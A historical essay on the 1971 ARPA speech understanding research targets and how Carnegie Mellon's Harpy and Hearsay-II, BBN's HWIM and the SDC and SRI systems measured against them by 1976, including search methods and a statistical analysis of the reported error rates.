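# The 1971 ARPA speech understanding targets and what had been achieved by 1976

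## What ARPA asked for and what the study group proposed in 1971

In May 1971, a study group published targets for a computer system that would respond correctly to spoken English sentences, to be demonstrated in 1976. Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a founder of artificial intelligence research, chaired the group. It wrote for the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the US Defense Department agency that funded much of American computing research and was renamed DARPA in 1972. ARPA adopted the targets and spent five years on a programme called Speech Understanding Research (SUR) to reach them. One system, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, met the targets, and ARPA then turned down a proposal for a successor programme.

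### Speech recognition before 1971

When someone speaks in isolated words, the silences between them mark where each word starts and stops, so a program can compare each whole word with stored patterns. In connected speech, words run together without such gaps, and a word's neighbours change how it sounds. Nilsson (2010), in a history of AI research, gives the example of "you", which sounds different in "are you" and "did you".

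Each uncertain word also multiplies the number of possible interpretations. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, gives the example of a listener who can't decide between "till" and "tell", or between "rings" and "brings", and so has four possible phrases to choose from. Ten such two-way choices in one sentence would give 1,024 possible sentences.

Bill Woods, of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), described experiments on this problem at an ARPA workshop in Washington in November 1975. According to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), people looked at spectrograms, which are plots of a sound's frequencies over time, and tried to write down the speech sounds without any help from grammar or meaning. They got about 25% wrong, even though they could list several possibilities. When a computer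 searched the vocabulary for words that fitted these partial transcriptions, and the readers could also consider what the sentence might mean, they identified 96% of the words. Nearly all the remaining mistakes were confusions of "a" and "the".

Woods argued against blaming the readers, because listeners also understood a single word spliced out of a taped sentence less well than one would expect. They needed two or three consecutive words for context, so a good part of what people seem to hear in connected speech comes from that context.

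The machines of the time mostly avoided the problem. In 1952, Bell Laboratories had built a recogniser for the digits zero to nine, spoken by one person. Such small vocabularies were still newsworthy in March 1967, when Science News reported on an IBM device that recognised "one" through "nine". BBN's LISPER program, described in *A Limited Speech Recognition System*, learned to identify an utterance as one of a small set of messages. It turned the sound into a sequence of states to reduce the effect of the speaker's rate and rhythm.

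The study group took two programs as its baseline. Ben Gold's program at MIT recognised single words, and he wanted to use it for spoken commands to a system on which an operator drew flow charts. The other program came from Stanford, where Vicens (1969), in *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer*, aimed at recognition in close to real time. He divided the analysis of connected speech into five steps: preprocessing the signal, cutting it into segments, classifying the segments, recognising the words and recognising the sentence. By 1969 a program on a PDP-10, a large research computer, could recognise 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy. But these were words and short commands, and Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon, a member of the group, later recalled an "almost total lack of experience with connected speech systems" in 1971 (Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*).

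Forecasts in the field had a poor record too. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and later one of the most influential figures in American computing, estimated that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM. He later joined Newell's group.

The harshest critic was John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had chaired the committee whose 1966 report effectively ended US government funding for machine translation. In October 1969 Pierce published a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, a chapter of an online history of AI, quotes its best-known lines. Pierce wrote that the field attracted money much as plans to make petrol out of water, fly to the moon or get gold from seawater did, and that most people who built recognisers behaved like "mad inventors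 or untrustworthy engineers".

Pierce's insults accompanied a good argument, which *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises. A native speaker of English on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, because people catch little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory and knowledge of the language. A machine that could transcribe anything anybody said would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and linguistic knowledge, which no machine had. A special-purpose machine could do very little. Pierce also complained that researchers were collecting experiences instead of running experiments, so a lot of money had produced no solid knowledge. Furui adds that this verdict led Bell Laboratories to stop its speech recognition research for several years.

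The minutes of the 1975 workshop support Pierce's claim. The person who transcribed Woods's talk from the tape apparently didn't know the word "formant", a resonance of the vocal tract, and repeatedly typed "performance" instead.

Researchers already had a reply to Pierce in 1969. A person who talks to a computer about one narrow subject can say only a limited number of sensible things, and a programmer can build those limits into the machine. The machine would then need to handle only that subject, rather than any topic, as Pierce's native speaker must. Researchers who made this argument conceded that sound alone is not enough, which Woods's spectrogram readers also found. How much knowledge a program would need to compensate remained in dispute, as did whether a task narrow enough to be feasible would still be worth anything.

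### From Roberts's request to the study group

Larry Roberts, who ran ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, asked for a speech system. Speech was attractive because people speak about three words a second and type about one, and because it leaves the hands free. If the system worked over the telephone, any telephone could serve as a computer terminal. Cordell Green, an army lieutenant who took charge of the office's AI funding in early 1970, remembered the instruction as "Do a feasibility study on a system that can recognize speech."

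According to Nilsson, whose account is the fullest, Green brought together ARPA's contractors and other speech researchers at Carnegie Mellon at the end of March 1970. They formed a study group under Newell and persuaded Roberts to describe the system he had in mind. Roberts initially wanted one that would accept continuous speech from many cooperative users over a telephone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, less than 10% semantic error and a response within a few times real time. His target date was 1973.

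The group met at BBN in May and at the System Development Corporation (SDC) in Santa Monica in July, then drafted its report. Carnegie Mellon's computer science department published it in 1971. A commercial edition, Newell, Barnett and Forgie's *Speech understanding systems*, followed in 1973.

In Woods's briefer account at the 1975 workshop, ARPA asked for 10,000 words, any number of speakers, real time and noisy input, all within three years. The experts talked for a couple of days, answered "No, we can't do that at all", and then offered a reduced set of objectives over five years. Woods's list is more demanding than the one in Nilsson's history, where Roberts asked only for cooperative users and a few times real time. Nilsson's version is safer to rely on because he drew on the study group's own record of Roberts's remarks. Both versions give the same vocabulary size and three-year deadline.

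Besides Newell, Licklider, Reddy, Green and Woods, the members were Jeffrey Barnett, James Forgie, Dennis Klatt and John Munson. At least four of the nine later worked for organisations that ARPA paid to build systems. Newell and Reddy were at Carnegie Mellon, Woods was at BBN, and Forgie was at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Klatt, of MIT, later wrote the standard review of the results. Several of the people who set the targets would therefore have to meet them, and one member was managing ARPA's AI funding. The group knew better than almost anyone what was feasible, but its members also had reason to choose targets that they could reach and that were ambitious enough for ARPA to fund.

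### The two sets of specifications

The initial requirements in the table below come from Nilsson. The 1971 targets come from the report's list as Erman and colleagues reproduce it, except for the example tasks, which come from Nilsson. "Not mentioned" means that Roberts set no limit on the point in the remarks Nilsson relays.

| | Initial requirements | 1971 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Continuous | Connected |
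| Speakers | Many, cooperative | Many, cooperative, with a General American dialect |
| Room | Not mentioned (Woods recalled "noisy input") | Quiet |
| Microphone | Telephone | Good-quality microphone |
| Tuning | Not mentioned | Slight tuning for each speaker; only natural adaptation by the user |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words, slightly selected |
| Syntax | Not mentioned | Highly artificial |
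| Task | Not mentioned | Highly constrained, such as data management or computer status |
| Interaction | Not mentioned | Graceful |
| Error | Less than 10% semantic error | Less than 10% semantic error |
| Speed | A few times real time | A few times real time on a machine that executes 100 million instructions a second |
| Date | 1973 | 1976 |

The study group kept the hardest requirements in Roberts's outline. The system still had to accept connected speech from many people and get fewer than one sentence in ten wrong. The group made the task easier by changing the other conditions.

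Several of the targets made the sound cleaner and more uniform. A telephone line adds noise and cuts off the higher frequencies, which help to tell consonants apart. A good microphone in a quiet room avoids both problems. "General American" meant that the builders didn't have to handle regional accents, and Woods said the programme would not try to cope with all the dialects of the country. "Cooperative" speakers are people who want the machine to succeed and won't mumble to test it. The tuning target let the builders adjust the system a little to each new voice. Users could adapt to the machine only as they naturally would, without training in how to talk to it.

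Other targets limited what a speaker could say. A 1,000-word vocabulary has fewer pairs of words that sound alike than a 10,000-word one, and "slightly selected" presumably allowed the builders to replace a few troublesome words. The artificial syntax probably mattered more. If the grammar permits only a handful of words after "list the", the program has to choose only among those, however large the whole vocabulary is. The average number of words that a grammar allows next is its static branching factor, which can differ enormously between two tasks with the same 1,000 words. The study group set no figure for it, so builders could make the task much easier by restricting the grammar and still stay within the targets.

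The group chose the task in the same way. At its May meeting it had considered questions about a database, questions about the state of a computer, and consultation about a computer's operating system. It kept the first two and dropped the consultant, which would have needed something closer to open conversation. These choices turned the 1969 reply to Pierce into a specification, in which the limits of the task substitute for a native speaker's knowledge.

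**Semantic error.** The error line counts sentences whose meaning the system gets wrong, so that it would act wrongly. This follows from the idea of speech understanding, since by Nilsson's definition a system has understood an utterance if it acts or responds appropriately, even if it misses some of the words. Sentence error is stricter and counts every sentence that the system fails to recognise word for word. For example, the spectrogram readers confused "a" and "the", but a program that makes the same mistake in a question about a database will normally still fetch the right records. The measure suited the purpose but was lenient, because many different word strings lead to the same action in a narrow task, and a system can mishear quite a lot and still score well.

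**Speed.** "Real time" means one second of computing for one second of speech. The group's target was "a few" times real time on an assumed machine that executes 100 million instructions a second (100 MIPS). Reddy put the limit this allowed at about 300 million instructions for each second of speech (300 MIPSS), which assumes that "a few" means three. The PDP-10 that Carnegie Mellon later used for Harpy ran at about 0.4 MIPS, so a program that used all 300 million instructions would have needed 750 seconds, or twelve and a half minutes, to process one second of speech.

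The group probably assumed a 100-MIPS machine because it wanted to know whether researchers could find a workable method, and was content to leave faster hardware to the computer industry. Nilsson's summary of the targets omits this assumption, which makes the speed target look far stricter than it was. A system could meet the target and still be much too slow to use on any computer its builders owned.

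The targets for vocabulary, error rate, assumed machine and date had numbers that an outsider could check, but the others were vague. Reddy's praise for the group for proposing specific performance goals "instead of setting vague objectives" is therefore about half right. The targets called for "many" speakers without giving a number, so a builder could test four people or forty and claim success. Nobody defined "slight" tuning, and "graceful" interaction could mean almost anything. KubeDojo's fuller version of the list also includes "a simple psychological model of the user", which is no easier to test. The table of targets also didn't specify how many sentences a test should contain or require every system to be tested on the same ones.

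### The odds, and the call for public data

The study group concluded that three years, the schedule Roberts wanted, was "not enough time" for a system that met the initial requirements, according to its report as quoted by KubeDojo. The same conclusions gave the reduced system "a reasonable chance of success" in five years. The last line of the targets describes the system as "demonstrable in 1976 with a moderate chance of success". Woods was more optimistic in 1975, writing that there was "a good chance that we may be able to do it" and that it was well worth the risk.

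"Moderate", "reasonable" and "good" are slightly different forecasts, and nobody attached a percentage to any of them. One reader might take "moderate" to mean one chance in three and another two in three. The wording also protected the group, since a failure would not prove a forecast of "moderate" chances wrong. Still, the forecast was modest given that ARPA had asked for much more, and the group promised only a research prototype that people could run extensively for exploration and testing.

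The report also gave advice on method that reads like an answer to Pierce's complaint about experiences and experiments. In a section headed "Public Data and Public Analysis", which KubeDojo quotes at length, the group warned that researchers would soon make claims about many kinds of systems in many conditions. Without good public recordings of known structure, nobody would be able to understand those claims or their basis. The group wanted data that several systems could process, so that people could see why one failed where another succeeded. It also wanted adequate task descriptions and hardware and software tools for measurement. Complete working systems would serve as the baseline for progress, since a component that does well alone may do badly once attached to the rest.

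The group believed that success required "widespread involvement by several technical communities". Those communities read little of each other's work. *Machine Recognition of Human Language*, a 1965 survey for electrical engineers, had noted that very little of the relevant literature appeared in their own journals, and had referred them to the work of phoneticians, linguists, psychologists and neurophysiologists. The group wanted the communities to cooperate and to have their systems evaluated. But the targets did not require anyone to use a common set of recordings, so shared measurement was only a recommendation.

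Roberts accepted most of the report. In October 1971 ARPA started the SUR programme with a budget of about $3 million a year and contracted Carnegie Mellon, BBN, Lincoln Laboratory, SDC and the Stanford Research Institute to build systems.

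## The systems built between 1971 and 1976

### The contractors

ARPA started the programme with five system builders, and by the end of 1975 three teams remained. Lincoln Laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) each tested a preliminary system in 1974, according to Lea in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*. SRI then teamed up with SDC, Lincoln Laboratory dropped out, and Carnegie Mellon and BBN continued separately. Lea, a former contractor who was reviewing the programme for the military, put its cost at $15 million over five years, in line with the original budget.

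ARPA also paid four specialist groups to support the builders. Haskins Laboratories studied how to cut speech into syllables. The Speech Communications Research Laboratory transcribed recordings and compiled pronunciation rules. Sperry Univac worked on stress and intonation, and the University of California at Berkeley took over a project begun at the University of Michigan. Frank Cooper of Haskins told the November 1975 workshop that the specialists' job was to get more information out of the sound itself, partly to help the builders and partly to lay foundations for later work.

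Not all of this reached the systems. At Sperry Univac, Lea had written a program that found about 90% of major phrase boundaries from the rise and fall of the voice, without recognising any words. He later listed stress and intonation among the kinds of knowledge most obviously missing from the systems, and wrote that the builders left some results out in the final rush to get restricted systems working. The Speech Communications Research Laboratory also studied whether all the systems could share one task, which would have given the programme the common measurement that Newell's group had recommended, but only Carnegie Mellon's two systems did so.

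### Hearsay-I and Dragon

Carnegie Mellon built a series of systems and expected to throw most of them away. Reddy explained that a designer faced 10 to 15 decisions, each with 3 to 10 feasible options, and he estimated that this allowed between one million and 100 million possible systems. The choices affected each other, so the group could judge an option only inside a complete working system.

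The group demonstrated the first of these, Hearsay-I, in June 1972. It had a vocabulary of under 100 words (Erman and Lesser, 1978, *Hearsay-II*). Separate modules handled sounds, grammar and meaning. One module proposed a word and the others rated it. The program worked from left to right, extending the best partial sentence and going back to the runner-up if every extension scored badly.

One of Hearsay-I's tasks was chess, where the meaning module rejected partial sentences that made no sense for the position on the board. According to the minutes by Science Applications, Inc., Reddy told the workshop that Hearsay-I got 52% of chess sentences right without this module and up to 80% with it. Chess was its best case, and over a wide range of tasks it got 69% of sentences and 45% of words wrong.

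James Baker, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, demonstrated a very different system called Dragon in April 1974. *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975) describes how Dragon replaced the separate modules with one network of states. Each path through the network represented one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. To recognise a recording, the program looked for the path that best matched it.

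Baker treated the network as a Markov model, in which the chance of moving to a new state depends only on the present state. The program couldn't observe the states directly. It had only measurements of the sound, taken every hundredth of a second, and each move between states made some measurements more likely than others. Let B(t, j) be the probability of the best path that ends in state j at time t. Then:

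B(t, j) = the largest value, over all states i, of B(t − 1, i) × P(i → j) × P(y | i → j)

Here P(i → j) is the chance of moving from state i to state j, and P(y | i → j) is the chance of the measurement y at time t, given that move. Dragon calculated B for every state at every moment and stored which previous state i gave the largest value. At the end of the recording, it took the best final state and traced the stored states back to the beginning to recover the sentence.

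The number of possible paths multiplies with every moment, but Dragon had to store only one score per state, because the best complete path through a state at a given moment must begin with the best path to that state. Dragon could therefore compare every pronunciation of every permitted sentence, at every possible timing, and one badly spoken sound could not make it discard the right answer early.

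Baker tested Dragon on 102 sentences from five tasks, with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words. It got 51% of the sentences and 17% of the words wrong. Reddy's figures for Hearsay-I and Baker's for Dragon both cover 578 words, so the two programs probably ran on the same recordings, and Dragon's improvement over Hearsay-I looks real. But Dragon was five to ten times slower. By Baker's formula, it needed 20.9 + 0.067n seconds of computing per second of speech, where n is the number of states in its network. That is about 179 seconds for his largest network, which had 2,356 states, and more than 1,000 seconds for 15,000 states, the size of network that Carnegie Mellon eventually needed for a 1,000-word vocabulary.

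### Harpy

Bruce Lowerre, another doctoral student, improved Dragon's performance. He and Reddy then worked out which design choices had mattered most in Hearsay-I and Dragon, and combined those choices in Harpy. Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving between states and searched only part of the network.

Most of the work took place before anyone spoke. Erman and colleagues describe a compiler program that first turned the grammar into a network of words, then replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations. Wherever two words met, it applied rules for how neighbouring words change each other's sounds. The main task was to answer questions such as "Which abstracts refer to theory of computation?" about a collection of computer science abstracts. With a vocabulary of 1,011 words, the finished network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile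 on a PDP-10.

When a user spoke, another program cut the recording into segments by separating silence from sound, then vowel-like sounds from the rest, and so on. It compared the middle of each segment with 98 templates of speech sounds, which the group had prepared from recordings of the same speaker, and scored how well each template fitted. It passed on all 98 scores, so it did not have to choose one sound for each segment.

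Harpy then matched the segments against the network from left to right, using beam search. At each segment it extended every surviving path to all the nodes that could come next and updated the scores. Where several paths reached the same node, it kept only the best. It then dropped every path whose score was too far below the best path's score.

A toy grammar in the paper by Erman and colleagues permits six sentences: "please help me", "please help us", and four that begin with "please show", continue with "me" or "us", and end with "everything" or "something". Suppose someone says "please show us everything" but slurs the word "show". The scores below are invented and count mismatches, so lower is better. The beam keeps any path within 6 points of the best. Each step here covers a whole word, but Harpy worked segment by segment.

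After two words, "please help" has 14 points and "please show" has 17, so both remain candidates. The third word fits "us" well (3 points) and "me" badly (8 points).

| Path | Score after two words | Third word | Total | Result (best is 17, cutoff is 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please help us | 14 | 3 | 17 | Kept |
| please show us | 17 | 3 | 20 | Kept |
| please help me | 14 | 8 | 22 | Kept |
| please show me | 17 | 8 | 25 | Dropped |

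The correct path is still in second place, but the grammar allows no more words in either "help" sentence, and the recording continues. If treating the remaining sound as silence adds 15 points, the "help" paths rise to 32 and 37. "Everything" adds 4 points and brings the correct path to 24, while "something" adds 9 and brings its path to 29. The cutoff is now 30, so both "help" paths are dropped, and "please show us everything" has the lowest score at the end of the recording. If the program had kept only the best path at each step, it would have chosen "please help" after two words and could not have returned to the correct path.

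The beam had a fixed width in points, so the number of surviving paths varied. When speech was unclear, many paths scored about the same, so Harpy kept them all and slowed down. When one path was far ahead, it kept few and sped up. It typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes, but it lost Dragon's guarantee of finding the best path, since a bad enough stretch of speech could push the correct sentence out of the beam. The developers set the width by trial and error.

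### Hearsay-II

Carnegie Mellon put its largest effort into Hearsay-II, which it began in 1973. The designers believed the kinds of knowledge about speech were too different to fit into one network, and they expected to keep changing their minds about which kinds they needed. So they put each kind into a separate program, called a knowledge source. The group wrote about 40 of these in three years.

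Knowledge sources communicated only by reading from and writing to a shared database, the blackboard, which had separate levels for segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each entry had a credibility rating and was a guess about part of the recording, for example that the word "today" occurred between two particular times. Each knowledge source had a condition and an action to perform when that condition was met. A new syllable on the blackboard, for instance, met the condition of the source that proposed words, which then posted words containing that syllable.

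Erman and Lesser note that more than 200 tasks were often waiting at once. Running them all would have filled the blackboard with competing guesses, so a scheduler estimated how useful each task would be, based largely on the ratings and lengths of the guesses involved, and ran the most promising.

Erman and colleagues follow the system through one question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which a user would ask to narrow down a list of articles. The recording lasted 2.25 seconds. From the sound, Hearsay-II first posted 90 words. Only "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman" were correct, and "any" and "Feigenbaum" were missing. Another knowledge source then looked for neighbouring words that the grammar allowed together and posted four starting points: "are" at the beginning (rated 97 out of 100), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75).

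The scheduler began with "are". The grammar allowed 292 words after it, and the sound ruled out 277 of them. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy", the name of the project's leader, rated highest at 85, while the correct word, "any", got only 65. Neither word rated high enough to pursue at once, so the scheduler moved to "and Feldman". The grammar allowed 100 words before that phrase, and the sound ruled out 76 of them. "Feigenbaum" rated highest at 80, ahead of "Weizenbaum" at 70.

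Working backwards from there, the system added "by" and then "any". "Are any" was already on the blackboard, so the system joined the two pieces into a complete sentence. It then dropped several dozen weaker guesses and tried the remaining alternatives, including a sentence that began "are Reddy cited by", before accepting the correct sentence. A last knowledge source turned the words into a command to keep only the articles by those two authors.

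In this example, the middle of the sentence came out correctly because the search could start from the end. The group's error rate was 33% with this flexible search and 53% with one that went left to right from the first word. But in SRI's and BBN's systems, some forms of left-to-right search did better. Erman and colleagues think this was because SRI and BBN started from single words, whose ratings are less reliable than those of word sequences. Starting from single words also did worse in Hearsay-II.

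The flexible approach failed at the lower levels of the blackboard. The stage that proposed words from sound found only about 75% of the words spoken, and on average about three or four wrong words outranked each correct one. These ratings were too poor to guide a search. The final version therefore processed segments, syllables and words in a fixed order and used flexible scheduling only for longer sequences.

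Hearsay-II was also finished late. The first complete version ran in January 1976 and got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. The group replaced much of it and assembled the final version in August, a month before the demonstration.

### HWIM and the SDC and SRI systems

BBN's system was HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean". It assisted the manager of a travel budget, and Wolf's *Voice Technology and BBN* lists requests such as "What is the round-trip fare to Chicago?" Like Hearsay-II, it proposed words from the sound and then extended the best ones. But its components called each other directly, in a fixed pattern that BBN had developed by having people play the parts of unfinished programs. Because the pattern was fixed, BBN could devise a scoring method which guaranteed that the first complete sentence HWIM found was the highest-rated one it could find.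 Hearsay-II had no such guarantee and needed a rule of thumb for when to stop. HWIM could also check a word by synthesising it and comparing the result with the recording.

SDC's system was for retrieving data by voice. According to Baker, it predicted likely phrases from the grammar, the topic and a simple model of the user, and then compared the predicted words with the sound, syllable by syllable. SRI had taken a similar approach. Walker (1973), in *Speech Understanding Research*, said SRI's system was distinctive in using grammar and meaning to guide the analysis of sound. SRI's first system had a separate set of Fortran routines for every word in its vocabulary. In a small test of 71 utterances, it understood 62% correctly, misunderstood 10% and could not interpret the other 28%.

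SDC and SRI built a joint system that answered questions about 265 American, Soviet and British warships. SDC's part processed the sound, and SRI's part handled grammar, meaning, conversation and overall control. A user could ask "What is the speed of the Lafayette?" and then "The Ethan Allen?", and the program would fill in the rest of the second question from the first.

Walker explains in *Research on Speech Understanding and Related Areas at SRI* that SDC lost its computer facility shortly after the joint system was running, which prevented thorough testing. SRI simulated the output of SDC's half and tried 16 combinations of search strategies on 60 sentences. The most accurate combination got 73% of the sentences right, with a vocabulary of just over 300 words. Because these results depend on how realistic the simulation was, the final comparison of the programme's systems left out SRI's.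 SDC took part with a system under its own name.

### Speed and flexibility

Harpy was fast because its language was fixed in advance. Its speed let it follow many doubtful paths at once, so a few badly matched segments seldom eliminated the correct sentence. But a user could say only what was in the network, any change to the grammar meant compiling again, and the network grew very large as the language became more complex. New knowledge also had to take the form of a graph that could replace a node. This was possible for the way words run together, but it is harder to see how it could be done for the course of a conversation, which SRI's program needed to interpret "The Ethan Allen?"

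In Hearsay-II a researcher could add, remove or rewrite a knowledge source without touching the others. Its designers also wanted it to respond sensibly when it recognised only parts of a sentence, or when the speaker strayed from the expected grammar. This flexibility slowed the program, because it had to keep comparing possible actions and choosing among them. Reddy put it at 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy. The builders avoided the blackboard where they could. Most knowledge sources kept private data, and the one that rated words was a miniature Harpy with a small network for each word.

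Slow programs also held back the research. Reddy told the workshop that a test run could take two hours at 25 times real time and 20 hours at 250 times. He said that slow systems with many good ideas often failed because of a few weak links. Harpy's lead over Hearsay-II came partly from tuning and better rules for word boundaries. Harpy took little computation to run, so the group debugged and tuned it much more. Erman and colleagues say Hearsay-II could equally have used the same rules. Looking back, Reddy thought that even the design of Hearsay-I would have been good enough to meet ARPA's targets with the later knowledge of speech sounds.

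Harpy needed the tuning. At the November 1975 workshop, ten months before the demonstration, Reddy reported preliminary results for three speakers on a programming-language task. Harpy got 25 to 48% right on test sentences and 80 to 100% right on what the minutes by Science Applications, Inc. call "timing sentences", probably a mishearing of "training sentences". Hearsay-II had no results to report yet.

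## The September 1976 results, target by target

In November 1975 Harpy got at most 48% of test sentences right for any of its three speakers. Ten months later it got 91% right on a different task with a 1,011-word vocabulary. According to KubeDojo, the group had this version running on 13 August 1976, and Lea dates the demonstration to 8 September.

Erman and colleagues reprint the results of the four final systems from a review of the programme that appeared in 1979:

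| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Semantic error | MIPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 3 men, 2 women | 1,011 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 man | 1,011 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 men | 1,097 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 man | 1,000 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Hearsay-II has two branching factors and two error rates because its developers tested it with two grammars. Other accounts agree with the table where they overlap. Reddy also gives a 5% error rate for Harpy, and Wolf wrote that HWIM understood about half of its test sentences when the project ended in October 1976. Harpy was the only system with an error rate below 10% for more than one speaker, and the only one whose test included women's voices.

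### Harpy against each target

In this table, "exceeded" means that Harpy beat the target or worked under harder conditions than the target required. The entries for noise level, microphone quality and user adaptation come from Erman and colleagues' description of the Hearsay-II test, since both systems were tested on the same task and recordings.

| 1971 target | Harpy in 1976 | Score |
|---|---|---|
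| Connected speech | Whole sentences, about seven words long | Met |
| Many cooperative speakers | Five | Open to dispute |
| Quiet room | Computer terminal room, above 65 decibels | Exceeded |
| Good-quality microphone | Medium-quality microphone, held close to the mouth | Met |
| Slight tuning for each speaker | 20 to 30 training sentences each | Open to dispute |
| Only natural adaptation by the user | None required | Met |
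| 1,000 words, slightly selected | 1,011 words, not selected to sound different | Exceeded |
| Highly artificial syntax | Artificial grammar, branching factor 33 | Met |
| Highly constrained task | Finding computer science abstracts | Met |
| Graceful interaction | No published result | Open to dispute |
| Less than 10% semantic error | 5% | Exceeded |
| A few times real time at 100 MIPS | 0.28 times real time | Exceeded |
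| Demonstrable in 1976 | 8 September 1976 | Met |

Five speakers is hardly "many", but the study group gave no number, so the result can't be called a failure either. The programme's steering committee avoided the word in its 1977 summary report, also called *Speech understanding systems*, which states that Harpy "accepts speech from five speakers". Carnegie Mellon also tested Harpy with more speakers on strings of spoken digits, which seems to have been a much easier task. Harpy got 2% of the words wrong with templates made for each speaker. Reddy reports that with one set of templates for everyone, it got 7% wrong over 20 speakers, ten of them new to the system, and up to 11% over the telephone. The method could therefore handle new speakers when the vocabulary was tiny, but Reddy gives no such result for the 1,011-word task.

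KubeDojo notes that retrospective reports also differ on the tuning, with some calling it "slight" and others "substantial". If the 20 to 30 training sentences were as long as Hearsay-II's test sentences, which averaged 2.6 seconds, they would come to about a minute of speech. That was little work for the user, but it was more than a small adjustment to the system, because all of Harpy's sound templates came from that speaker's recordings. HWIM and SDC's system used no training sentences.

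Nobody appears to have tested graceful interaction. The 1979 review left it out when restating the goals, as did Wolf when quoting the targets in 1977. The tests scored sentences one at a time, so they couldn't show how well a user and the system would recover from a misunderstanding. Harpy could recognise only the sentences in its network, so it might answer the wrong question if a user said something outside the grammar.

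### Speed

Harpy needed 28 million instructions to process one second of speech (28 MIPSS), less than a tenth of the 300 MIPSS that the target allowed. On the 100-MIPS machine the study group assumed, this would take 0.28 seconds, which is faster than real time.

Harpy actually ran on a PDP-10 at about 0.35 MIPS. One second of speech took 28 / 0.35 = 80 seconds to process, so a 2.6-second sentence took about three and a half minutes. Harpy met the speed target comfortably, but on this computer it was too slow for conversation. Carnegie Mellon estimated the cost at about $5 a sentence, according to KubeDojo.

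The vagueness of "a few times real time" matters only for HWIM, whose 500 MIPSS would be five times real time on the assumed machine. HWIM misses the target if "a few" means three, but just meets it on the looser reading of 200 to 500 MIPSS that Harpy's developers later used.

### Reconciling the error rates

Published accounts give Harpy both 91% accuracy and 5% error. The first figure is for word-for-word recognition, and the second is semantic error. If both come from the 184 test sentences, Harpy got some of the words wrong in about 17 sentences and the meaning wrong in about 9 of those. In the other 8 or so, the errors did not change the meaning.

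Harpy's word error was 3%. At seven words a sentence, that is about 39 wrong words, or more than two for each of the 17 sentences it got wrong. It apparently tended to miss several words together, which makes sense for a program that had to choose a complete permitted sentence.

For Hearsay-II, the test for meaning was exact. Erman and colleagues counted an interpretation as correct if it produced the same database query as the true wording would have. Even so, its published semantic error is 9%, 16% or 26%:

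- The 9% comes from 22 sentences in the simpler grammar, in September 1976.
- The 16% is for the same grammar, but Reddy obtained it from about 100 recordings that belonged to the training data.
- The 26% is for the more complex grammar. It can't come from 22 sentences, since five errors would be 23% and six would be 27%. Reddy gives the same 26% for his 100 or so recordings, so the 1979 review probably took it from there.

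The developers kept making small improvements until the end of 1976. They then reported 9% again, on 23 new sentences, and had cut the computation from 85 to 60 MIPSS.

The 16% is surprising because a program normally does better on the recordings used to develop it, yet Hearsay-II did worse on those than on new sentences. The two results may come from different versions of the program, or the difference may be due to chance. If the true error rate was 16%, a test of 22 sentences would produce two errors or fewer about 29% of the time.

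### Sampling error

A test on a limited number of sentences gives only an estimate of a system's true error rate. If each sentence is an independent trial, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured error rate and n is the number of sentences. For Harpy, with about 9 errors in 184, this is 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval, which would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests, extends roughly two standard errors each way. That simple rule breaks down when errors are few, so the intervals below use Wilson's correction for small counts.

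| System | Errors (approximate) | 95% interval for semantic error |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 9 in 184 | 3% to 9% |
| Hearsay-II, simpler grammar | 2 in 22 | 3% to 28% |
| HWIM | 69 in 124 | 47% to 64% |
| SDC | 41 in 54 | 63% to 85% |

Harpy's whole interval is below 10%, so the claim that it met the error target is sound for these five speakers. But the margin is thin, and the interval treats the sentences as independent. Sentences from one person aren't fully independent, because a voice that matches the templates badly will cause many errors. If this clustering made the 184 sentences equivalent to only about 130 independent ones, the top of the interval would reach 10%. The calculation also doesn't show how accurately Harpy would have recognized a sixth speaker.

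Hearsay-II's 9% error rate formally met the target, but one more error would have raised it to 14%. The test was too small to distinguish a system that met the target from one that missed it badly. Erman and Lesser, two of its developers, wrote only that Hearsay-II "came close to" the goals, and they had tested it with a single speaker. HWIM and SDC's system missed the target by far more than chance could explain.

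### Unequal tasks

The systems performed different tasks, which is the main objection to ranking them by these numbers. The 1971 targets fixed the size of the vocabulary but not the difficulty of the grammar. HWIM's grammar allowed an average of 196 possible next words, about six times as many as Harpy's, and SDC's allowed 105. Lea wrote that BBN and SDC had wanted to handle a sizeable part of spoken English, and that this seems to have kept them from testing, refining and constraining their systems enough to reach 90%. He added that the field had no way to tell whether 50% on a hard task is better or worse than 95% on a much easier one.

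An experiment with Hearsay-II supports the objection. Erman and colleagues tested several combinations of vocabulary and grammar, using 34 sentences with each. With the tightest grammar, increasing the vocabulary from 250 words to 1,011 raised the number of misunderstood sentences from two to four. With the vocabulary held at 250 words, a looser grammar raised it from two to seven. These counts are small, but the rise from 16% to 26% on Reddy's 100 or so recordings, where the vocabulary stayed at 1,011 words, fits this pattern. The study group specified the vocabulary size but not how tight the grammar should be, which seems to have mattered more.

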